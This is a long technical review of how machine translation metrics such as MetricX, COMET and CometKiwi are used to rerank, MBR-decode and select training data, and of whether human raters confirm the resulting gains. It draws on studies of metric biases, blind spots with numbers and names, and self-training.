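Some of a metric's errors are systematic, meaning that it overrates or underrates every translation with a certain property. *Penalizing Length* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines such a bias for length as the average predicted quality of translations of a given length minus their true quality. The same definition works for any other property. The remaining errors are one-off. They aren't strictly random, because a metric gives the same text the same score each time, but they follow no pattern. For example, the metric may score "departs" higher than "leaves" in one sentence and lower in the next.

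Finetuning has to fit one set of parameters to perhaps 200,000 examples. If the selected translations are consistently a little shorter, the model can learn to write shorter translations. If they alternate between "departs" and "leaves" for no reason visible in the source, the examples conflict and the model learns nothing from the variation. Training should therefore pass on mainly what is predictable from the source, so the metric's systematic preferences should transfer more fully than its one-off scoring errors. This is a hypothesis that a study of translation would have to test.

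In the best-of-256 example, the score gain is 4.0 points. If a quarter of the error variance is systematic, that gain consists of 2.0 points of quality, 0.5 of systematic error and 1.5 of one-off error. A model that learns everything except the one-off error gains 2.5 points, 80% of which is quality, compared with 50% for the selected translations. This overestimates the model's quality gain, because some quality is also one-off, such as getting a rare word right. If only half of the quality gain transfers to the model, its score rises by 1.5 points, two thirds of which is quality.

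The hypothesis makes predictions that someone could check:

- A finetuned model should gain less on the selection metric than reranking the original model's samples does, and human raters should confirm a larger share of what it gains.
- What inflation remains should be visible as habits, such as shorter sentences or favourite constructions, that turn up across all kinds of text.
- More training sentences should wash out the one-off errors but leave the habits in place. With very few sentences, the model may memorise both.

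The first of these needs human ratings of a reranked and a finetuned version of the same model. The hypothesis would also not be very reassuring if the systematic part were the harmful one, as with the broken translations above.

Metrics can have a slight but systematic preference for translations of a certain length. Zhang and colleagues collected 1,759 pairs of translations, one shorter and one longer, that two professionals had judged equally good. An unbiased metric would favour the shorter one half the time. The QE version of MetricX-24 did so in 56% of cases for translations out of English, and CometKiwi did so in 60% for translations into English. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to mark errors, instead favoured the longer translation in nearly 60% of cases. In a separate test, all six QE metrics gave lower scores to longer passages even when every sentence in them was correct.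 Zhang and colleagues traced this in MetricX-24 to its training data, which contained few long texts without errors.

A preference of 56 to 44 would hardly matter for one sentence, but over 200,000 training examples it is a consistent bias that the model learns during finetuning.

### Known blind spots

Numbers and names are the best-documented weakness. Amrhein and Sennrich drew 100 samples per sentence for German–English and English–German and applied MBR decoding with different metrics. In one example, the translation changed the year a band member left from 1970 to 1980. When they checked the suspicious cases by hand, 4.4% of numbers were wrong with BLEU as the selection metric and 4.6% with chrF++, which compares character and word sequences. The error rate was 7.2% with the 2020 version of COMET and 16.6% with a 2021 version trained on MQM ratings. Beam search got more numbers right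 than MBR decoding with any of these metrics, so selection added errors that the model would otherwise have avoided.

Amrhein and Sennrich then made small changes to correct translations and measured the drop in COMET score. Altering a noun lowered the score by 0.232 points on average, altering a name by 0.068 and altering a number by 0.037. A candidate with the wrong year can therefore score higher than one with a clumsy noun. They retrained COMET with about 61,000 artificial examples of wrong numbers and names, roughly a tenth of its training data. This helped, but selecting with the retrained COMET still produced more of these errors than selecting with chrF++.

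The evidence on newer metrics is mixed. *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection* (2026), an English–Greek study, tested CometKiwi on pairs of translations, one correct and one with a single error. CometKiwi scored the correct one higher in 98.7% of the pairs with a wrong name, but in only 72% of those with a wrong date or time. *LocQE* (2026), on quality estimation for localisation, describes its model as "not sensitive enough to errors in long numbers". The English–Greek pairs are also an easy test, because the two translations differ only in the error. Candidates in a pool of samples differ in many ways at once, and the penalty for a wrong name has to outweigh all the other differences.

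In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) damaged the human reference instead of the translation, for example by changing the painter Vicente Siso to Pablo Picasso. This should lower the unchanged translation's score, but swapping names raised it in 27% of cases for xCOMET-XXL, a large COMET model that also marks error spans, and in 23% for MetricX-24-XXL. References in the wrong language raised the score in 12% and 14% of cases, and reversed negations in only 7% and 4%. These results are most relevant to MBR decoding, where the references are samples that may contain a wrong name.

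Empty output is a lesser problem. Zouhar and colleagues found that COMET-22 gave empty lines an average score of 0.34 to 0.39, compared with 0.80 to 0.86 for a real system. CometKiwi scored the empty line above the real German–English translation in 8 of 550 cases, but to be selected, an empty line would have to outscore every other candidate in the pool.

Output in the wrong language is more dangerous because it can score nearly as well as a correct translation. How well it scores depends on how closely the languages are related. Ukrainian in place of Russian lowered the COMET-22 score only a little, as described earlier, whereas Chinese cut it by more than a third. Recent metrics still have this weakness. *Mending the Holes* gives an example in which an English sentence was translated into Korean instead of Chinese. The Korean scored 97.9 out of 100 on xCOMET, and MetricX-24 gave it only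 2.4 of a possible 25 error points, compared with 3.1 for English output that merely reworded the source. In *TAPO* (2026), a study of multilingual mathematical reasoning, source text copied word for word often got high xCOMET scores, while CometKiwi was more robust. The 2020 version of COMET had penalised copying heavily in Amrhein and Sennrich's test, so a newer metric isn't safer in every respect.

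The gap between score and quality is broader for informal writing. In *When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations* (2026), a study of social media posts, 29% of all samples were translations that xCOMET scored above 0.7 but people rated 1 or lower, on a scale where error-free translations averaged 2.3. Cultural errors, such as a misunderstood allusion, accounted for 26% of the whole dataset but 47% of this group.

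A blind spot in the metric matters only if the model makes the error often enough for it to appear in the samples. Almost any model sometimes gets years wrong or misspells names, so selection can favour translations with these errors if the metric doesn't penalize them. If an English–German model never drifts into Dutch, a metric that overrates Dutch won't affect which of its translations are selected.

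## Do human judges prefer the translations a metric picks?

A model finetuned on metric-selected translations learns to imitate them. If people find those translations no better than the model's ordinary output, the model has no real improvement to learn from them, even if the metric scores them higher.

The answer depends on which of the model's ordinary translations the metric's picks are compared with. Greedy decoding and beam search usually give better translations than a single random sample, so a metric can pick well from a pool of samples and still not beat them. Training a model on its own random samples should leave it unchanged, so picks that beat random samples may be enough to improve it. But greedy and beam output take far less compute to produce than hundreds of samples, so most studies use one of them as the baseline.

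### Results up to 2023

In *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021) were the first to use neural metrics for MBR decoding. They drew 1,000 samples per sentence from a translation model with 375 million parameters, and nine professional translators rated the results with MQM. For English–German, the error score fell from 2.03 with beam search to 1.57 with MBR decoding using an early version of BLEURT, and to 1.66 using a newer one. For German–English, beam search already scored 0.35, and the drop to 0.30 or 0.27 wasn't statistically significant.

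In the German translations, MBR decoding with the newer BLEURT reduced several kinds of major error. Terms that didn't suit the context fell from 151 to 98, awkward phrasing from 66 to 46, mistranslations from 70 to 58 and omissions from 18 to 7.

MBR decoding failed with a smaller model of 93 million parameters. It raised the BLEURT score by 0.8 points over beam search, but professionals rated its translations 3.55 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 4.31 for beam search. Freitag and colleagues concluded that MBR decoding needs good candidate translations.

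Human judges rated QE reranking below beam search even with the larger model. Beam search scored 4.47 and MBR decoding 4.67, while reranking scored 4.05 with COMET-QE, an early QE version of COMET, and 3.44 with a newer version of COMET-QE. Some of the translations QE reranking chose were unrelated to the source. The candidate pools contained such text because the team had sampled without restriction. Comparing candidates with each other helps MBR decoding reject it, but QE reranking doesn't do this.

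*Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (Fernandes, Farinhas et al., 2022) compared four ways of selecting a translation. The first two were COMET-QE alone and MBR decoding with COMET. The third, a tuned combination, was a weighted sum of four QE metrics' scores and the model's own log-probability, with the weights chosen to give the highest COMET score on a set of sentences with human references. The fourth used the tuned combination to shortlist candidates for MBR decoding. Human raters scored the translations from 1 to 5, and † marks a significant improvement over beam search.

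| Method | English–German, large model | English–Russian, large model | English–German, small model | English–French, small model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 4.28 | 3.62 | 3.68 | 3.92 |
| COMET-QE alone | 4.19 | 3.25 | 3.67 | 3.63 |
| Tuned combination | 4.33 | 3.65 | 3.90† | 4.05† |
| MBR with COMET | 4.27 | 3.66 | 3.79† | 4.05† |
| Tuned combination, then MBR | 4.30 | 3.72† | 3.83† | 4.09† |

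COMET-QE alone raised the COMET score in all four comparisons, but the human rating fell clearly in two, slightly in a third and barely in the fourth. Annotators also marked individual errors in the large models' translations. With COMET-QE, major errors rose from 139 to 204 in German, and critical errors rose from 49 to 80 in Russian. The tuned combination cut major errors from 139 to 109 in German and from 239 to 141 in Russian, although the improvement in the overall score was significant only for Russian.

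The early evidence therefore counted against reranking with a single QE metric of that generation. It mostly favoured MBR decoding, as did the 2023 results with epsilon sampling described earlier.

### Gemini 1.0 Pro in 2024

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, repeated the comparison using a large language model and newer metrics. They prompted Gemini 1.0 Pro with five example translations and drew 128 translations of each source by epsilon sampling. The human study used 400 segments in each of six language pairs. For each source, a single rater marked the errors in all the versions under MQM, so differences in strictness between raters could not favour one method.

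The table shows the average error scores, where lower is better and † marks a significant difference from greedy decoding. The last two rows combine metrics.

| Selection | All pairs | English–German | Chinese–English | English–Swahili | English–Hausa | English–Hindi | English–Malayalam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy decoding) | 1.52 | 2.22 | 2.56 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.95 | 1.74 |
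| MBR with MetricX | 1.59 | 2.38 | 3.15† | 1.08 | 1.07 | 0.70 | 1.70 |
| Reranking with MetricX-QE | 1.77† | 2.32 | 3.05 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 1.09 | 2.60† |
| MetricX-QE, then MBR with MetricX | 1.53 | 2.13 | 2.81 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 1.84 |
| Average rank over several metrics | 1.27† | 1.89 | 2.49 | 0.75† | 0.85 | 0.78 | 1.31† |

The study also tested six other single metrics, each on some of the language pairs. For English–German, MBR decoding scored 2.74 with xCOMET-XXL and 2.07 with COMET-22. Reranking with the largest CometKiwi scored 2.96, significantly worse than greedy decoding. For Chinese–English, all five single metrics did worse than greedy decoding. A metric built for African languages gave significantly worse translations into Swahili, and one built for Indian languages did the same for Malayalam.

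Across the 24 comparisons between a single metric's picks and greedy decoding, the metric's picks had a higher error score in 18 (significantly in six) and a lower one in six (never significantly). If selection made no difference, about one of the 24 results should be significant by chance, in either direction. So selection with a single metric made translations worse in some of these cases, and any benefits were too small to detect with 400 segments.

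Over the 14 language pairs in the automatic evaluation, reranking with MetricX-QE raised xCOMET-XXL scores from 82.3 to 84.4 and scores from the largest CometKiwi model from 76.8 to 78.3, while COMET-22 and BLEURT scores fell slightly. But in the six pairs with human ratings, people rated the reranked translations significantly worse overall.

One Chinese sentence from the study shows how this can happen. A customer has phoned to ask whether an order has been shipped, and the seller answers "not yet" and promises to send it in the afternoon. Greedy decoding produced a slightly clumsy but accurate translation, which the rater gave one error point. MBR decoding with either MetricX or xCOMET-XXL picked a smoother sentence that begins "The seller said that they don't have it in stock yet". The rater gave it 11 error points, 10 of them for accuracy. Yet MetricX predicted fewer errors for this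 translation (0.26) than for the greedy one (0.66), even when Kovacs and colleagues scored it against the human reference.

### Combining several metrics

In the same study, selecting with several metrics together reduced errors. Kovacs and colleagues ranked the 128 candidates on each metric from 0 (best) to 127, then picked the candidate with the lowest average rank. The version in the table used every tested metric whose licence allows commercial use. There were 9 to 11 of these depending on the language, including MetricX, COMET-22, BLEURT and several that count shared words or characters. The error score fell from 1.52 with greedy decoding to 1.27 (p < 0.001).

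In the online order example, the two metrics that favoured the "in stock" translation were outliers. COMET-22 and CometKiwi both scored it below the greedy translation. Choosing by average rank gave a translation that kept the meaning, although the rater marked two minor fluency errors in it.

The earlier calculation with chance errors, where selecting from 256 candidates gained 2.0 points of quality, shows how much combining can help. Suppose a developer averages nine such metrics. If their errors are independent, the variance of the average error falls from 1 to 1/9, and the quality gain is

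2.83 / √(1 + 1/9) ≈ 2.7

This is close to the 2.83-point gain from a perfect metric. But learned metrics share many errors. If the errors of any two metrics have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of their average falls only to 0.56 and the gain is about 2.3. Adding more metrics of the same kind would then increase the gain by almost nothing.

Averaging ranks instead of scores also limits how much one metric's very large error can affect the choice. Suppose one of the nine metrics ranks a mistranslation first and the other eight rank it around 60th. Its average rank is about 53, however high the first metric scored it, so a candidate that all nine rank around 20th beats it. This doesn't help if most of the metrics overrate the same mistranslation.

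Two results from the human study fit this account. The first is for a procedure that needs less compute, which shortlists 32 candidates by QE and then applies MBR decoding. With only MetricX-QE and MetricX, which are closely related, it scored 1.53, no better than greedy decoding. With the wider set of metrics it scored 1.27, so variety mattered more than having a second metric. Second, the average-rank method did equally well, at 1.28, without the metrics that count shared words or characters, so its benefit didn't depend on pulling the choice back towards the most common wording.

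Fernandes and colleagues' tuned combination had pointed the same way two years earlier, although it also used the model's log-probability.

### Why do the results conflict?

Kovacs and colleagues suggest that because models have improved, selection has fewer errors to fix, and its harm now outweighs its benefit. They point out that greedy decoding mostly scored better than the professional reference translations (in five of the six language pairs, all but Chinese–English), whereas the human translation was far ahead in the English–German study of 2021. This comparison is weak evidence, though, because references vary in quality. In the 2021 study, a German–English reference with critical errors scored worse than every machine system.

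In 2025, Tan and colleagues compared models of different strength by translating from English into Japanese with five sizes of Qwen2.5, an open language model. They used CometKiwi to pick the best of 1,024 samples. Four bilingual annotators scored 50 segments per model size on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model size (parameters) | One random sample | Best of 1,024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 | 16.5 |
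| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 | 22.8 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 | 9.6 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 | 5.9 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 | 5.2 |

Selection helped every model, but the two largest gained much less than the two smallest. This fits the idea that better models have less room to improve. But the baseline is a single random sample, and small models produce more bad samples, so part of their larger gain comes from avoiding those. Greedy decoding might have avoided many of them too, so the table doesn't contradict the 2024 study. It does show that a QE metric can pick translations much better than a model's average sample, which is the minimum required for self-training.

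A base model can also be too weak for selection to help. In 2021, MBR decoding harmed only the weaker model, because its samples were too poor. Selection may help most when the model is good enough to supply decent candidates but not so good that its greedy output already has few faults.

A second suggestion is that earlier gains came mainly from fluency and style, and that language models are now fluent without help. The error types in the 2024 study partly support this. Its "Other" category covers errors in style, terminology and local conventions such as date formats.

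| Selection | Accuracy errors | Fluency errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy decoding) | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| MBR with MetricX | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Reranking with MetricX-QE | 1.06 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Average rank over several metrics | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

Fluency made up less than a fifth of the greedy translations' error score, so improving it could lower the score only a little. Selection with MetricX still improved style and terminology, but these gains were smaller than the loss in accuracy. The limited room to improve fluency can explain why the benefit of selection shrank, but not why accuracy got worse. In the 2021 study, selection with BLEURT had reduced mistranslations and omissions as well as clumsy phrasing.

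Kovacs and colleagues tentatively attribute the loss of accuracy to the fact that MetricX, as they used it for MBR decoding, doesn't take the source text as input, so it can give a high score to fluent but invented content that many samples share. This can't fully explain the loss, because translations picked with MetricX-QE, which does use the source, had even more accuracy errors. BLEURT, like MetricX, doesn't use the source, yet picking translations with it improved accuracy in 2021.

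They also checked whether unfamiliar kinds of text had made the metrics less reliable, since the German and Chinese test sets included speech transcripts and social media posts, which are rare in the metrics' training data. They found no clear pattern and set this explanation aside. In English–German, MBR decoding with MetricX had slightly lower error scores than greedy decoding on speech (3.37 against 3.59) and on social media posts (1.17 against 1.29). Its worst result was on news, the most familiar material, where the error score rose from 1.95 to 3.47. In Chinese–English, it did significantly worse than greedy decoding on user reviews and product manuals.

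The choice of metric remains a possible cause. MBR decoding got its favourable MQM results in 2021 and 2023 with BLEURT as the metric, but raters in the 2024 study judged no translations picked with BLEURT. Kovacs and colleagues instead measured how well each untested metric's scores agreed with the human ratings they had, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for perfect agreement. When they scored translations against the samples, BLEURT reached 0.134 for English–German and MetricX 0.089. For Chinese–English, BLEURT reached 0.271 and MetricX 0.289. They concluded that another single metric would probably not have done much better. As they acknowledge, however, this test covers only translations that other methods had already picked, so it can't rule out that picking with BLEURT would still have beaten greedy decoding for English–German.

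Volunteers and professionals may also weigh fluency against accuracy differently. In *Unlocking Latent Discourse Translation in LLMs Through Quality-Aware Decoding* (2025), bilingual volunteers compared greedy and metric-selected translations of TED talks on features that depend on the surrounding text. They judged the selected versions correct more often for every feature, though they sometimes preferred the greedy version when the two differed little in meaning. Their comments suggest that the selected translations read more naturally even where they contained errors. Professionals using MQM would have penalized each such error by up to five points, so a method that gains fluency but loses accuracy can look better to volunteers than to professionals.

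The loss of accuracy has the most direct support of these explanations, because it appears in the errors the raters marked. Its cause is still unclear. The studies differed in model, metrics, baseline and most of their languages, and nobody has yet varied these one at a time and had people rate the translations.

### Do larger pools give better translations?

The first few candidates bring most of the gain. In *Quality Estimation Reranking for Document-Level Translation*, Mrozinski, Kang and colleagues (2025) generated multiple translations of whole passages between English and Japanese and used various QE metrics to pick the best. With a 7-billion-parameter language model and CometKiwi as the selection metric, the BLEURT score was 47.8 for one candidate and rose to 49.4, 50.5, 51.3, 52.0 and 52.5 with each doubling of the pool up to 32. The fifth doubling added less than a third as much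 as the first, whereas it would have added slightly more than half as much if quality and errors were normally distributed. One possible reason is that a few samples are very bad, and even a small pool is enough to avoid them.

With a poor selection method, choosing from a larger pool can produce worse translations. Mrozinski and colleagues also prompted a language model to list each candidate's errors and picked the candidate with the fewest. As the pool grew from 2 to 32 candidates, the COMET-22 score of the chosen translations fell from 72.9 to 71.3, below the 72.6 of an unselected sample.

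For pools of hundreds of candidates, the results depend on which metric or person judges the translations. Freitag and colleagues found that MBR decoding overtook beam search on BLEURT with 8 candidates for English–German and 13 for German–English, and that the score was still rising at 1,000. This was expected, since BLEURT was also the selection metric. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, scores on all the neural metrics kept rising up to 1,024 candidates for widely spoken languages. Scores on metrics that compare the wording with a reference peaked at 16 to 32 candidates and then declined slightly. The annotators saw only the results for 1 and 1,024 candidates, so we can't tell from their ratings whether quality peaked in between.

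In *Quit While You're Ahead*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found a hint that selecting from more candidates sometimes overfits the metric. Their method generates candidates eight at a time and stops once the best score has hardly changed over several batches, instead of always generating 512. They compared the two approaches using a language model as the judge, which gives negative points for errors. With Hy-MT2, the best of their three translation models, and CometKiwi as the selection metric, early stopping scored −2.03 on the WMT 2024 texts and the full pool scored −2.37, although the full pool had the higher CometKiwi score (0.837 against 0.829). Early stopping also scored better with the judge on the 2025 texts, −4.65 against −4.88.

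The effect didn't appear in every setting. For Qwen3-8B, the weakest of the three models, the judge preferred the full pool to the same early stopping in both years. With MBR decoding and COMET-22, stopping early made almost no difference to Hy-MT2's score on the 2024 texts. The high sampling temperature of 1.2 probably put more odd translations into the pools than usual. Chen and colleagues collected no human ratings, so either the selection metric or the judge may have scored the extra candidates wrongly.

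Tan and colleagues' English–Icelandic experiment provides a clearer case. For one sentence about prison oversight, the best CometKiwi score with one candidate was 0.30, for an incoherent attempt at Icelandic. With 256 candidates, the best score was 0.41, for a translation containing a long stretch of Chinese. With 1,024, it was 0.80, for a translation almost entirely in Chinese. Such a translation would have scored highest in the smaller pools too, but the model produced them too rarely for those pools to include one.

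## Does a model trained on the picked translations improve, or only its score?

A finetuned model learns whatever it can generalise from the selected translations to new text, so its own output may lack some of their faults and some of their merits. The selected translations and the finetuned model therefore need separate tests. In 2023, Finkelstein and colleagues tested both and had professionals rate some of the results.

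### The experiments with QE and MBR finetuning

The team had trained its small English–German translation model on 89.4 million sentence pairs and the English–Japanese counterpart on 8 million. They picked one of the 256 candidates for each source sentence by QE reranking with MetricX-XXL-QE, a QE version of Google's 2022 metric MetricX-XXL. For German, they also picked one by MBR decoding with BLEURT. COMET20 was the main held-out metric, and the test texts came from WMT 2022.

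The experiments had three phases:

1. The model translated a small set of sentences for which human translations existed: 30,426 for German, from the WMT test sets of 2009 to 2019, and 1,000 for Japanese. This allowed a comparison with finetuning on the human translations of the same sentences.
2. The model translated 200,000 sentences from Common Crawl. Some runs started from the base model and others from the "reference-finetuned" model, which had already learned from the human translations of phase 1.
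3. The large language model PaLM-2 Bison translated the same 200,000 sentences in place of the small model.

The table shows the English–German results for self-training. Higher is better in every column, including MetricX-XXL, which predates the versions that predict error points. The MetricX-XXL scores come from the reference-based version, which is closely related to the QE version that picked the examples. A † marks a significant COMET20 gain over the starting model.

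| Model | BLEURT | MetricX-XXL | COMET20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, beam search | 76.78 | 80.52 | 57.79 |
| Base finetuned on beam output (phase 1) | 76.14 | 79.99 | 57.08 |
| Base, MBR finetuning (phase 1) | 77.34 | 80.36 | 58.02 |
| Base, QE finetuning (phase 1) | 77.24 | 81.25 | 59.63† |
| Base finetuned on human translations (phase 1) | 77.49 | 81.53 | 60.95† |
| Base, MBR finetuning (phase 2) | 77.79 | 81.42 | 59.94† |
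| Base, QE finetuning (phase 2) | 77.57 | 81.43 | 60.49† |
| Reference-finetuned, then beam output (phase 2) | 77.00 | 81.01 | 60.06 |
| Reference-finetuned, then QE finetuning (phase 2) | 77.86 | 81.63 | 61.11 |
| Reference-finetuned, then MBR finetuning (phase 2) | 78.50 | 81.72 | 61.49 |

QE finetuning in phase 1 raised the base model's COMET20 score, whereas finetuning on beam output lowered it. Human translations helped considerably more per sentence. A model finetuned on only 5,000 of them reached 59.60, about the same as QE finetuning on all 30,426 sentences. For the reference-finetuned model, the gains from self-training were too small to be significant, but finetuning on beam output again lowered the score, by 0.89.

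The weaker Japanese model gained more. QE finetuning on 1,000 sentences raised its COMET20 score from 47.04 to 51.39, slightly above the 50.96 it reached when finetuned on human translations of the same sentences. QE finetuning on the Common Crawl sentences brought the base model to 53.73 and the reference-finetuned model to 56.69. In a smaller German–English test, QE finetuning raised the score by 3.33 points and MBR finetuning raised it by 1.54, while finetuning on beam output did not change it.

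QE finetuning improved the base model on the held-out metric in all three language pairs. COMET20 is a weaker check on MBR finetuning, because it was trained on the same human ratings as BLEURT.

### What the professional translators found

Nine translators rated five English–German systems with MQM.

| System | MetricX-XXL | COMET20 | MQM (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, beam search | 80.52 | 57.79 | 1.422 |
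| Base model, QE reranking | 82.92 | 59.21 | 1.289 |
| Reference-finetuned | 81.53 | 60.95 | 1.183 |
| Reference-finetuned, then QE finetuning on its own output | 81.63 | 61.11 | 1.099 |
| Reference-finetuned, then QE finetuning on PaLM-2 output | 82.15 | 62.35 | 1.085 |

Self-training lowered the reference-finetuned model's error score by 0.084 points, equivalent to one fewer major error in about 60 segments. The paper gives no significance test for this difference, so it may be due to chance. Both the metric and the human ratings improved, which counts against divergence between them.

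COMET20 ranks the five systems in the same order as the translators did. MetricX-XXL ranks the reranked base model first, while the translators ranked it fourth. The rate k from the definition of score inflation gives an estimate of how much MetricX-XXL exaggerates the gain from reranking. Finetuning on human translations, which did not involve MetricX, raised MetricX-XXL by 1.01 points and lowered the error score by 0.239, so k is about 0.24 per point. At that rate, the 2.40 points that reranking added should have lowered the error score by 0.57, but it fell by only 0.13, less than a quarter as much.

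The same calculation shows little inflation in the finetuned models' metric scores. Self-training added 0.10 points on MetricX-XXL, which predicts a 0.02 drop in the error score, and the actual drop was 0.08. With PaLM-2 as the teacher, the model gained 0.62 points, which predicts a drop of 0.15, and the actual drop was 0.10. The rate behind these predictions is rough because it comes from a single pair of systems. The self-trained model's metric gain was also too small to contain much inflation.

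The translators didn't rate the case where inflation was more likely, in which the base model was finetuned directly on its own output. QE finetuning raised MetricX-XXL by 0.73 points in that case. They also didn't rate any MBR-finetuned model, any model finetuned on beam output, or any Japanese translations. Because the beam output control wasn't rated, it isn't certain that selection caused the drop from 1.183 to 1.099, although the COMET20 results suggest it did.

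The team also used BLEURT scores to choose among the saved versions of each model, so some of the BLEURT gain after MBR finetuning may come from this second selection with the same metric. This is less of a concern for QE finetuning, which used a different metric to pick its examples.

### How much of the gain survives training

The same metric can be used to rerank the base model's samples or to select translations for finetuning that model. Comparing the gains from the two shows how much of the selected translations' advantage the finetuned model learned. All gains below are relative to the base model with beam search, and the finetuned models are from phase 1. Bold marks the selection metric or, for QE, its reference-based version.

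| Metric | QE reranking | QE finetuning | MBR decoding | MBR finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-XXL | **+2.40** | **+0.73** | +1.77 | −0.16 |
| BLEURT | +1.23 | +0.46 | **+4.31** | **+0.56** |
| COMET22 | +0.72 | +0.50 | +0.54 | −0.01 |
| COMET20 | +1.42 | +1.84 | +1.56 | +0.23 |

QE reranking raised MetricX-XXL, the selection metric, from 80.52 to 82.92. QE finetuning raised it only to 81.25, which is 30% of that gain. On the two held-out metrics, finetuning achieved 130% of reranking's gain on COMET20 (59.63 against 59.21) and 69% on COMET22. The finetuned model may not be better than the reranked output, since it scored higher only on COMET20, but it kept a much larger share of the gain on both held-out metrics than on the selection metric.

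This is what the earlier hypothesis about one-off errors predicts. Decoding may also contribute, because the reranked translations are sampled and occasionally contain an odd word that beam search avoids. Beam search alone can't explain the result, since the base model used it too.

MBR finetuning fits this pattern less well. The model kept 13% of the gain in BLEURT and 15% of the gain in COMET20, so training lost most of the real improvement along with the inflation. Evidently, a model may not learn to translate better even when the selected translations really are better.

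The training set seems to have been at least part of the problem. After MBR finetuning on the 200,000 Common Crawl sentences, the base model gained 1.01 BLEURT points, 23% of the gain from MBR decoding, and 2.15 COMET20 points, 138% of the gain from MBR decoding. That is close to the pattern for QE finetuning. The Common Crawl set was larger than the phase 1 set and also came from a different kind of source. The phase 1 sentences came from news, whereas the test also covered conversations, online shopping and social media. On conversations, all three models finetuned on their own news translations, including the one finetuned on beam output, scored lower on COMET20 than the base model, while the phase 2 models scored higher.

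Finkelstein and colleagues also measured how many word sequences the outputs shared. The outputs of the MBR-finetuned and QE-finetuned models resembled each other more than either resembled the selected translations its model was trained to imitate. The models' common starting point and decoding method probably account for much of this similarity, but it also suggests that the models learned each metric's specific preferences only weakly.

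### More candidates, more sentences, more rounds

As mentioned earlier, picking translations from 256 candidates gave no better a finetuned model than picking from 32. If training passed on the metric's errors in full, the stronger selection should have changed the model. The reranked translations did get better with larger pools, but the finetuned model outscored them at every pool size. Most of what the extra candidates added was apparently too irregular to learn. The paper doesn't break this experiment down by metric, so a small rise in inflation could have gone unseen.

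The number of source sentences mattered more. The team finetuned the reference-finetuned model on a random 30,000 of the Common Crawl sentences and compared the result with finetuning on all 200,000.

| Training on top of the reference-finetuned model | BLEURT | MetricX-XXL | COMET20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.49 | 81.53 | 60.95 |
| MBR finetuning, 30,000 sentences | 78.33 | 81.72 | 60.06 |
| MBR finetuning, 200,000 sentences | 78.50 | 81.72 | 61.49 |
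| QE finetuning, 30,000 sentences | 77.70 | 81.53 | 60.62 |
| QE finetuning, 200,000 sentences | 77.86 | 81.63 | 61.11 |

MBR finetuning on the smaller set raised BLEURT by 0.84 points but lowered COMET20 by 0.89. This is the study's clearest sign of overfitting to the selection metric, though no human rated that model's translations. With 200,000 sentences, BLEURT rose only a little further, while COMET20 recovered and passed its starting value. The Japanese results look similar. When the base model was QE-finetuned on 200,000 sentences instead of 1,000, its MetricX-XXL score stayed at 78.4 and its COMET20 score was 2.34 points higher, though the kind of text also changed.

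More data improved the held-out score much more than the selection score, which is consistent with the prediction that one-off errors average out over many sentences. Systematic errors should have remained, but metrics alone can't show how large they were.

The team also tried a second round of QE finetuning, using new samples from the finetuned English–German model for the same 30,426 sentences. COMET20 fell from 59.63 to 58.06, and MetricX-XXL fell from 81.25 to 80.48, slightly below the base model. Overfitting to the metric would have raised the score on the selection metric, so this was a different failure. A plausible cause is ordinary overfitting to a small set of sentences used twice.

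### When a stronger model supplies the translations

Training on PaLM-2 Bison's translations produced a better English–German model than self-training did, which is unsurprising for a much larger teacher. The scores of PaLM-2's selected output are more puzzling. Finkelstein and colleagues had PaLM-2 translate the test texts and the Common Crawl sentences with three decoding methods. They then took the small model already finetuned on reference translations and finetuned it on the Common Crawl translations from each method.

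| PaLM-2's decoding method | MetricX-XXL of PaLM-2 | COMET20 of PaLM-2 | MetricX-XXL of the student | COMET20 of the student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 83.59 | 63.23 | 81.62 | 61.61 |
| QE reranking | 84.29 | 60.86 | 82.15 | 62.35 |
| MBR decoding | 84.73 | 63.76 | 82.85 | 63.62 |

QE reranking raised PaLM-2's own MetricX-XXL score by 0.70 points and lowered its COMET20 score by 2.37. In Japanese, MetricX-XXL rose by 0.81 and COMET20 fell by 2.73. The selected translations look overfitted to the metric, and in a later study by Kovacs and colleagues, raters marked more errors in another large model's QE-reranked output than in its greedy output. But the German student model trained on the reranked translations scored better than the one trained on greedy translations on both metrics, as well as on BLEURT and COMET22.

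One possible explanation is that the student learned mainly the strengths of the reranked translations, because the strengths were consistent and the faults irregular. COMET20 may also have scored PaLM-2's reranked output too low. The translators could have settled this, but they rated only the output of the student trained on the reranked translations (error score 1.085).

*Don't Throw Away Data* also found that a better teacher did not always produce a better student. In its English–German experiments, the smallest student trained on MBR picks scored 0.681 on BLEURT with the weakest of four PaLM-2 teachers and 0.669 with the largest, although the largest translated much better itself. Other students were trained on random samples from the teacher, which controls for the variety of sampled text in a way that beam output can't. They did no better than students trained on beam output or human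 translations, and clearly worse than those trained on MBR picks, so the gain came from selection rather than variety. However, BLEURT was used both to pick the translations and to produce most of the scores, and no human raters took part.

### A large language model trained on its own output

Small models make many errors that selection can remove. Finkelstein, Vilar and Freitag tested whether self-training also helps a strong model. Their NewsPaLM dataset contains news translated between English and German by PaLM-2 Bison. Each direction has about one million single sentences picked with BLEURT and 0.8 to 0.9 million longer passages picked with MetricX. They finetuned PaLM-2 on these translations and compared it with the original model, which they prompted with five examples. In this study, lower MetricX scores are better.

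| PaLM-2 Bison | MetricX, English–German | COMET22, English–German | MetricX, German–English | COMET22, German–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no finetuning | 1.62 | 84.54 | 2.25 | 85.36 |
| MBR finetuning (sentences) | 1.14 | 85.64 | 1.91 | 86.26 |
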